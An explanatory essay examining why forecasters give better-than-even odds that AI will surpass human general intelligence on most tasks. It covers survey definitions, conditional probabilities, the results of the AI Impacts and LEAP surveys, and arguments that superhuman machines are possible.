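# Why some forecasters think AI will probably surpass human general intelligence on most tasks

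## What the claim says, and what would make it true

Forecasts of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how likely machines are to one day outperform people at most of the tasks people do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the best-known version of the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" far better than any person at every kind of intellectual work, including the design of machines. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed scientists who publish at the leading AI venues about when such machines might arrive. Other groups poll panels of experts and of forecasters with good track records. Many respondents give a probability above one half.

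Someone outside the field may wonder how forecasters can be more than 50% sure that AI will ever surpass people, let alone within twenty years. Intelligence does not seem simple, and AI may be superb at some parts of it but poor at others, such as finding a question worth asking and designing an experiment to answer it. Computers keep getting faster, but nobody has shown that speed is all that machines lack. If AI one day automates its own development, progress will be quicker, but it may still stop short of human general intelligence.

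The example of scientific research is now somewhat dated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, describes the evidence on automating AI research as mixed, partly because real researchers work towards ambiguous goals and wait a long time to learn whether an improvement worked. The rest of the doubt remains, and its strength depends on what "surpass people" means.

The wording of the claim matters a great deal. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can achieve it. Months earlier, a larger panel using a much stricter definition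 had given 2050 as its median year for AGI's arrival. The Cybernews poll is small and the two groups contain different people, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions.

### Which tasks, and how many

AI Impacts uses two thresholds in its surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the October 2023 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The second threshold, full automation of labour, is reached when somebody could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

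The word "every" makes these thresholds very demanding. If machines could do every occupation except one, labour would not yet be fully automated.

In theory, the two events should fall close together, since an occupation is either one complex task or a bundle of tasks. But in 2023, the dates by which respondents gave each event a 50% chance were about 70 years apart. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the gap was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that the questions were asked in different contexts. Respondents forecast full automation only after estimating dates for four particular jobs and naming an occupation likely to be among the last automated. That exercise may well have made them think more concretely about what "every" includes than the HLMI question did.

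"Most" is an easier standard than "every", because a machine that can do every task can also do most of them. A consistent forecaster therefore can't give "most" a lower probability than "every". Müller and Bostrom asked about the easier version in 2012 and 2013. The questionnaire appended to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) also uses the name HLMI, but for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a lower standard because it requires the machine to handle most professions rather than all of them, and to match a typical person rather than outperform workers. Anyone comparing HLMI dates across surveys has to check which definition each survey used.

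Some definitions of AGI cover only non-physical work, so a system could meet them without being able to do any physical task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the stricter panel mentioned above. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, while costing no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote on the same page describes the standard differently, as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which in a field like mathematics is far above the 90th percentile. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, sets its AGI threshold at automating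 the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

### Better than whom

Chalmers compares machines with individual people. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The scale assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Doubters dispute this, and Chalmers openly adopts it as a simplifying assumption. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so a machine can qualify whether or not it understands anything or is conscious.

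Comparing AI with humans task by task avoids the need for a single scale, but requires choosing which humans to compare it with. No one person performs every job as well as its best practitioner. AI Impacts (2022) therefore takes the whole human population as the standard, but counts the cost of each task as the labour of the one person who does it. It defines "superhuman" AI as a set of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially exceed it on some, so a collection of specialist systems could qualify even if none had general intelligence. That seems right for questions about jobs or scientific output, since a hospital does not need its surgeon to do the accounts. But readers may take "surpass human general intelligence" to mean that one system can do any task, which is a stronger claim.

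Machines do not improve at all skills at the same rate. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, observes that a machine which had just acquired the last human skill would already be far better than people at many others, as computers have long been at arithmetic. A machine that at least matched people at everything would therefore be well above them overall, and the even match that "human-level" suggests would probably never happen.

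### Feasible, built and in use

The claim also depends on whether AI must actually be doing the work or only be capable of it. For single tasks, Grace and colleagues count something as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year, should it choose to. For HLMI and full automation of labour, they instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Even specialists can miss this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) wrongly describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

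Building a superhuman system is a separate step from being able to build it and from adopting it. A laboratory might be able to make one and decide against it, or a government might forbid it. Once one exists, employers may still keep their staff for years because of habit, law or customers' tastes. AI Impacts (2014), discussing what "human-level AI" means, gives the example of waiters. If a few diners insist on a human waiter, machines have not taken over every job, but the exception matters little. The doubter's question is about what somebody builds, so a system could count even if nobody has lost a job to it.

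Definitions also differ on how much the machine may cost. A machine that matched a person for ten billion dollars a year would show that AI can reach human ability, but it would not affect the labour market. Grace thinks such a machine could plausibly come years before one that costs no more than a human worker. HLMI has to be cheaper than people, while the LEAP version of AGI may cost up to five times as much as a person. Some forecasters ask instead about "transformative AI", which is defined by AI's effect on the world rather than its ability. As *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes, systems that only complement people on some tasks could have that effect, so transformative AI could arrive without HLMI.

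### A system that cannot clean a kitchen

Suppose a company sells a system that does desk work, from tax law to theoretical physics, better than every professional and for less than their salaries. But no machine can clean an ordinary kitchen as well and as cheaply as a person. Has AI surpassed people?

| Threshold | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts surveys) | No | Cleaning is a task, and being human is no intrinsic advantage in it |
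| Full automation of labour | No | Cleaners still have an occupation that machines cannot take over |
| HLMI (wording of 2012–13) | Unclear | Whether desk jobs make up "most human professions" |
| AGI (LEAP panel) | Yes | Only non-physical tasks count |
| Superhuman AI | Probably not | Physical work is too large a share of all tasks for the rest to be "virtually all" |
| AI+ | Probably yes | Whether clumsiness counts against intelligence |

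The "no" verdicts may not last, depending on why the system can't clean a kitchen. If the obstacle is that nobody has yet built a good enough robot, a system that outdoes every engineer might design one within months, and cleaning would then be feasible in the survey's sense almost at once. If the difficulty is in perceiving and handling a cluttered, unfamiliar room, it could last much longer, and most people would also call it a gap in intelligence.

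The natural reading of the doubter's question is a middling one, that at some point somebody will have built AI systems that together do most tasks, especially mental ones, better than people. The desk system meets this standard if only mental tasks count, and comes close if all tasks do. HLMI forecasts are relevant but don't match this reading. They understate its probability because HLMI requires AI to be able to do every task. They also overstate it because HLMI only has to be feasible, while this reading requires that somebody has built the systems.

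### Credence, conditions and dates

A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person assigns to a claim. Nobody can calculate the probability of this claim from past cases, as an insurer calculates the risk of fire, because no species has ever built machines that could replace it at work. Portfolio gives the same caution about the survey's figures on catastrophe, which are expert judgements about something unprecedented, not measured frequencies. Still, someone with a credence of 0.6 should value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at about $60, and roughly six in ten of the claims to which that person gives 0.6 should turn out true.

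"More likely than not" means any credence above 0.5. A forecaster at 0.6 still thinks there is a 40% chance that machines will never surpass human general intelligence on most tasks. Showing that no law of physics forbids superhuman machines rules out a credence of zero, but does little to show that the claim is likely. Someone whose credence is below 0.5 also has a forecast to defend, because they think machines will probably never surpass us, at any point in the future. Not knowing how the remaining problems will be solved is a reason to be unsure, but it does not by itself favour "never".

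Many published figures are conditional probabilities, that is, probabilities of one thing on the supposition of another. The rule for combining them is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(B) \times P(A \mid B),$$

where $P(A \mid B)$ is the probability of $A$ supposing that $B$ is true. The LEAP forecast has this form. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the supposition. With it restored, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 about 60%, so even odds fall somewhere between those years. (This is rough, because medians from a group need not combine as one person's numbers would.)

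The HLMI forecasts are conditional, because Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". If someone gives HLMI a 90% chance on that assumption, gives the assumption itself an 80% chance, and gives HLMI a 30% chance if the assumption fails, their overall credence in HLMI is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. Chalmers attaches a similar condition, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

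The probability that something happens by a deadline can only rise or stay level as the deadline moves later, so a person who gives 80% by 2100 must give at least 80% to "ever". But a person who gives a low probability for the near future may still give a high one for the long run. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and also gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. For this reason Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against quoting a single median year. He merges the task and occupation questions from the 2023 survey and gives two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, though many of them may still think it will happen eventually.

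### The argument in outline

The case for a credence above one half has four steps: machines that outperform people at most tasks are possible; methods that people have, or will find, can produce them; people will try, because such machines would be enormously valuable; and nothing will permanently stop them. AI Impacts makes a similar argument from physical possibility, feasibility and incentives, and concludes that somebody will probably build superhuman AI. The credence in each step assumes that the earlier steps hold, so the credences multiply. Four steps at 0.9 give about 0.66 and four at 0.8 give about 0.41, so a person can find every step likely and still have a credence below one half in the conclusion.

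## What forecasters and researchers say

Few forecasters publish a probability for each of those steps. Most give only a probability or a year for the conclusion, and explain their reasoning in a comment, if at all. The published figure closest to the doubter's question comes from LEAP, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting current events.

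### LEAP's 80%

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, collected its AGI forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, they gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

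Without the condition, even odds fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. To narrow that down, the conditional probability $p$ at the date of even odds has to satisfy

$$0.8 \times p = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.625.$$

A probability of 62.5% is halfway between the experts' 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches it in 2057 or 2058. The experts' 50% and 75% dates are further apart than their 25% and 50% dates, which suggests that the probability rises more slowly over time, so it may reach 62.5% a year or so earlier than the straight line does.

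The product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 30%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 20% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 27%, 16% and 47.5%, with a median of 27%. The two methods give the same answer if the experts rank in the same order on both questions. That may be roughly true of LEAP, since people who feel sure of AGI probably also tend to expect it sooner.

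The 80% is a forecast of what a panel will say. AGI could exist while half the members still dispute whether it meets the definition, or they could agree too soon because a system is exceptionally good at law and physics. Few of the present members will be alive in 2099, so respondents also had to imagine their successors. The remaining 20% includes cases where AGI never arrives, where it arrives after 2099, and where the panel can't agree. The median expert's credence that such a system will exist at some point is therefore probably at least 80%.

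Forecasts of a panel's opinion are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would pick each as the best match, then presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected in November 2025 that nobody had asked for probabilities, and the institute corrected its wording. The average expert thinks that 23% of the panel will choose the "rapid" scenario, but someone could think that and still be certain that "rapid" will lose the vote. The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake because its answers are probabilities, though they are probabilities of a majority verdict.

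A median also doesn't show how far the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from the uncertainty each expert expresses. If the AGI question follows that pattern, a fair number of experts put the probability well below 80%, and some may put it below 50%. The same paper reports that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence, so the panel's members are not just repeating the companies' claims, at least about speed.

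### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts surveys a larger and more technical group. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of the survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
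|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio, which gives the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. The expected date for full automation became 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then became earlier again.

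Much of the shift toward an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) happened in the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If respondents had based their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for particular tasks, the two should have moved by more similar amounts. ChatGPT launched between the surveys, and it may have changed researchers' general sense of the field's direction more than their view of any one skill.

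Wording has effects of a similar size. AI Impacts gives a random half of its respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asks for the probability of HLMI by each. It asks the other half how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the fixed-years group reached 50% after 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group after 17. Because respondents were assigned at random, the difference must come almost entirely from the form of the question.

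The gap between HLMI and full automation is harder to explain. Only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue undisrupted. Dropping that assumption should make the date later, but probably not by 56 years. In the LEAP figures, removing a condition the experts considered 80% likely moved the date by which they gave even odds by seven or eight years. The rest of the gap may come from the questions about particular jobs that preceded the full-automation question, or from respondents taking "all occupations" to mean more than "every task".

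AI Impacts' method of combining answers matters as much as the question's wording when estimating whether machines will ever do every task. It fits the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. A researcher who answered 5% in ten years, 10% in twenty and 20% in fifty might believe that machines will never do every task, but the fitted curve can't represent that belief because it always rises towards 100% eventually. A related problem affects respondents who are given fixed probabilities and asked for the year in which they would reach each one. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that machines will ever do every task can't name a year for 90%.

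The survey therefore can't show how many researchers think the answer is "never", but it does show how likely they thought each milestone was within the years they considered. For HLMI, the average probability passed 50% within fifty years in both versions of the 2023 question, so respondents on average thought HLMI would more likely than not arrive eventually, assuming undisrupted science. For full automation, the 50% point in 2023 was 93 years away, well past the last year that half the respondents answered about, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. These numbers give some support to doubters who insist that AI must be able to automate every occupation, though the 2024 date falls just inside this century.

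### Who answers

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

When nine in ten researchers don't answer, those who do could easily differ from the rest. Researchers who find the subject exciting or alarming may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it, and they may also expect more from AI. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a check can only compare traits that are known for nonrespondents, which don't include their opinions about HLMI.

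Another bias probably runs in the opposite direction. Employees of the leading AI companies tend to expect faster progress than academics do, but they publish less and less at the six venues, so the sample most likely includes too few of them. The data were also more than 18 months old at publication, and much had happened in the meantime.

Another objection is that the survey treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the economic and political forces that also shape the outcome. For example, a researcher who improves image models has a good idea of why last year's methods failed, but no particular insight into whether governments will permit a given technology in 2070.

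### Forecasters from outside the field

Superforecasters have roughly the opposite strengths to AI researchers. They have a record of predicting events such as elections and wars, and less professional reason to believe in AI. If the high figures came only from researchers' faith in their own field, superforecasters should be much more sceptical.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters expected AGI later than experts did. The tournament asked both groups how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would have affirmed by a given year that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Both groups were small, with about thirty superforecasters and at most fifteen experts answering, and the forecasts closed at the end of October 2022, a month before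 ChatGPT appeared.

In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters' overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%, roughly twice what the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050. The chance by 2100 is 80%, close to the tournament's 75%. The people and the definitions differ, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that the excitement of the past four years moved the expected date earlier and did not create the high odds that AGI will eventually arrive. The tournament's superforecasters, a group with no special tie to AI, gave similar odds before most people had used a chatbot.

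In 2022, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who have followed AI closely, estimated an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if no catastrophe came first. Prediction markets tend to give earlier dates. Their central estimates had reached the 2030s by early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five types of forecaster and found that every group had brought its estimates forward in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

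Superforecasters' skill at short-range questions may not carry over to whether AI will surpass human general intelligence, since nobody has a track record on questions about 2100. They earn the title on questions that settle within months or a few years, with plenty of precedents and quick feedback on mistakes.

### Doubting the method but expecting the result

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported that 76% of the researchers it surveyed doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. This seems to contradict the forecasts above, and sceptics often cite it as evidence that most experts reject them.

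It's evidence against one route. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of success, and thinks that if it fails there is a 75% chance that people will eventually find some other method that works. Her overall credence is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8,$$

which is exactly the LEAP median. To fall below one half, she would have to give the other methods less than 37.5%. That is a respectable opinion, but it is a separate one, and the AAAI question didn't ask about it. The communities overlap as well, since the society's own conference is one of the six venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Probably a good many people hold both views at once.

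The AAAI result counts against confident forecasts for the next few years, because new methods take time to find. How much it counts depends on what respondents took "current methods" to mean. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and listed four sources of progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. A respondent who took "scaling" to mean only the first could reject it and still expect a great deal from the other three.

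### How recent forecasts have turned out

Long-range forecasts can't be scored yet, but short-range forecasts by similar people can. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of LEAP. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

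| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 to 4 hours by end of 2026 (LEAP medians) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
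| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than those of most other panellists, so most of them missed by more than he did. The most striking miss was in mathematics. The median researcher in the 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, only around 2054. LEAP's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have yet to validate it fully, which may take years, but Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other significant open problems by October.

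One person did this scoring, and he had already argued publicly that AGI might come soon. He also chose which forecasts to revisit. The errors are huge on tests with answers that a computer can check, and modest for the use of AI at work. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. A doubter can fairly reply that forecasters misjudged AI's performance on tests but not its effect on the world.

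Todd's explanation of his errors is more relevant to the doubt. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend held. He had also expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. In mathematics, at least, the gap turned out to be small. People who doubt that AI will ever surpass human general intelligence because they think machines can only reproduce known answers should therefore doubt it somewhat less. This is weaker evidence for those who doubt that machines can manage a long, poorly defined project, because ideas are easiest to check in mathematics.

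The errors also matter because a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to raise her estimate next year, she already has reason to raise it today. The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round of the AI Impacts survey. Those rounds question different people each time, but LEAP can follow the same ones. It asked members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Judged by their later ratings, both groups had started too low, though three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

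Superforecasters may already have corrected for this. In the 2026 wave, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, whereas the experts expected this by 2030.

### How much the agreement is worth

A majority of 1,580 researchers sounds like a lot of evidence. How much it really is depends on whether they would all be wrong for the same reason. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ respondents are worth as much as

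$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 1,580 are worth about ten people. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth two. Nobody knows the true value, but it can't be close to zero. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, and many forecasters read the same handful of essays on timelines. The XPT went further and had its participants try to persuade one another. Adding more respondents from the same community does almost nothing to fix this.

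Selection bias affects some groups more than others. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk research polled attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, long before the date that LEAP's experts imply. People seldom devote their careers to the dangers of a technology they don't expect to arrive. Superforecasters are less exposed to this bias, so their 80% is more persuasive than the same figure would be from people who build AI. However, the superforecasters who join a panel about AI have also chosen to do so.

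Forecasters can also agree on a forecast for conflicting reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's impact but disagreed deeply about why. Some saw data centre construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring. When people reach the same forecast from incompatible premises, at least some of them are relying on a bad argument.

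A doubter could work out how far to update on these answers by estimating how much more likely forecasters would be to give them if AI will one day surpass people than if it never will. Someone who starts with a 40% probability that it will has odds of 2 to 3. If the answers are twice as likely in the first case, the odds become 4 to 3 and the probability rises to 57%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, it rises to 44%. The lower ratio is right if any permanent obstacle is still far off, because forecasters in both cases would have seen the same test scores in 2026 and drawn the same conclusions. The higher ratio is more reasonable if such an obstacle would already have left some trace, such as a class of tasks on which each new model did no better than the last.

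## Why machines better than people are thought possible

If machines better than people at most tasks were impossible, no amount of money, effort or clever methods would produce them. The usual argument that they are possible begins with the human brain, a physical object weighing about 1.5 kilograms that already does what doubters think no machine can do.

### What brains prove

AI Impacts begins its case by arguing that the laws of physics allow matter to do human work, since brains do that work and are made of ordinary matter. A doubter can still hold that only living tissue can do it, or that people will never make anything else that can.

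A single human brain doesn't prove that one machine could do every job, because a brain may have room for only one career's worth of knowledge. Such a machine might have to store much more than a brain does, and cost much more. The proof is instead the human population, which AI Impacts also uses as its standard of comparison. The population shows that physics allows a large collection of specialists, which is enough if a set of systems can count as superhuman AI. If the claim is about a single system, it needs a further argument, for example that a machine's memory can be expanded beyond the limits that a skull places on a brain.

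The proof also stops at the human level. A population of brains can't show that anything could do better than its best members.

### Room above the best people

Some tasks leave no room for machines to do better than people. Two people who know tic-tac-toe will draw every game, and no machine can improve on perfect play. AI Impacts also points to tasks in which people already get nearly all the available value, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. A machine could still do these tasks faster or more cheaply, which matters for a definition like HLMI that includes cost.

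Even after centuries of study, the best human play in Go was evidently far below what is possible, and people had no good way of telling until something played better. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none.

Games are the easiest place to show that machines can do better than people, because they have exact rules and a score. AI Impacts thinks a wide range of other tasks leave similar room for improvement over human performance, but says it has not seen anyone carefully assess how many. Proving theorems and designing drugs are probably like Go, since nobody supposes that the best mathematician is near the limit. If most ordinary work were instead like tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly,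 machines could only match people on quality and could surpass them only in speed and price.

Machines also have physical advantages. Nick Bostrom listed several in *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts quotes a summary of them by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

| Property | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the parts | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A chip runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
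| Speed of signals | Some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, over optical links |
| Size | The skull and the body's energy supply set a limit | A supercomputer can fill a warehouse |
| Endurance | Tires in hours and declines over decades | Need do neither |
| Copying and editing | Nobody can duplicate a brain or edit it directly | Owners can copy and alter software easily |

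The chip is about ten million times faster than the neuron, and the optical signal about a million times faster than the nerve impulse. But these ratios compare parts, and a single firing may do the work of a great many chip operations. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, give figures that allow a rough check. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second it simulates. An electrically realistic model needs 1.2 million, and a more detailed one needs a thousand to ten thousand times more again. A human brain has a little under $10^{11}$ neurons, so simulating all of them in real time would take between

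$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} = 10^{14} \quad \text{and} \quad 10^{11} \times 10^{10} = 10^{21}$$

operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. On arithmetic alone, it could have run the simplest model at a hundred times the speed of life and the most detailed at a hundred-thousandth of it. Whether machines think faster than brains therefore depends on how much of a neuron's detail matters, which nobody knows, and on whether a machine needs to imitate neurons at all. The advantage in copying doesn't depend on either. Once one system has learned a job, its owner can run ten thousand copies without training ten thousand people.

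Chalmers does not find it very plausible that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since our ancestors' brains had to run on scarce food and fit through the birth canal, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Nor does he find two weaker claims very plausible: that we are at a local peak with no easy path upwards, and that we can create intelligence only up to exactly our own level. The local peak is harder to rule out for a machine that copies the brain's design than for one with a different design.

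### Possible things that nobody can make

Something can be physically possible even if no one can make it on purpose. AI Impacts gives the example of Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes. That exact arrangement of water was possible, because it happened, but people may never be able to recreate it. The phrase "Niagara ten minutes ago" identifies one arrangement without giving the position of any drop. Even with a nearly complete description, people would have to place the water with impossible precision, and chaotic motion would soon make the copy differ from the original.

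A hash function is a purely mathematical example of the problem. It turns any input, such as a password, into a short scrambled string. Anyone who has a string the function produced knows that a matching input exists, but if the function is well designed, finding one could take longer than the age of the universe.

AI Impacts says only that these difficulties don't appear to apply to intelligence, but there is further support for the claim, which needs it. Niagara Falls is hard to re-create because the result has to match one particular waterfall, whereas people can build a different waterfall. Similarly, AI engineers don't have to re-create one particular brain in one particular state, only build some system that does the tasks. The hash function is hard to reverse because a guess with one wrong character produces a completely different string, so the searcher can't tell that the guess was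 close. AI engineers can tell when they are making progress, because they can see that one system translates slightly better than another.

This reply fails if the feedback disappears before the human level. People already create human-level intelligence by having children. AI Impacts grants that this doesn't obviously mean people can build an intelligent system that isn't a human brain, but thinks it strongly suggests they can.

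### Copying a brain

Chalmers offers a route that needs hardly any theory of intelligence, which is to simulate a brain. He calls this emulation, and means a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument has three premises:

- The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that interact according to laws.
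- People will at some point have the capacity to emulate this machine.
- An emulation of it would be AI of at least human level.

One argument concludes that human-level AI will follow unless something prevents it. The argument is supported by the points that every organ other than the brain appears to be a machine, that computers can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a system which behaves like an intelligent person is intelligent by the behavioural standard the argument uses. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible has to reject at least one premise.

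**One premise is that the brain is a machine.** The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected this in 1961, citing Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a person can see that this statement is true, and so must be more than any machine that follows the rules. The usual reply is that a person can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules might describe her own reasoning. The argument also has little to do with most tasks, since no job consists of proving the statement that one's own rules leave unprovable. By October 2026, machines had helped to solve hundreds of open mathematical problems, though whether Lucas was right remained unsettled.

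Chalmers takes more seriously the view that something nonphysical, such as consciousness, acts on the brain and affects what people do. If so, a complete copy of the physical brain might not behave like the original. He has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled. Even if this view is right, machines would stay less capable than people for good only if most tasks required the nonphysical ingredient and it couldn't be built into machines. Each task that a machine learns to do as well as a person turns out not to require it.

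One argument for AI assumes that people will be able to emulate the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human thought relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be some other kind of mechanism, which engineers might build. If Penrose is right, AI needs unusual hardware. Dreyfus's point has held up well, but it now weakens the case for doubt, because the leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following symbolic rules that a programmer wrote.

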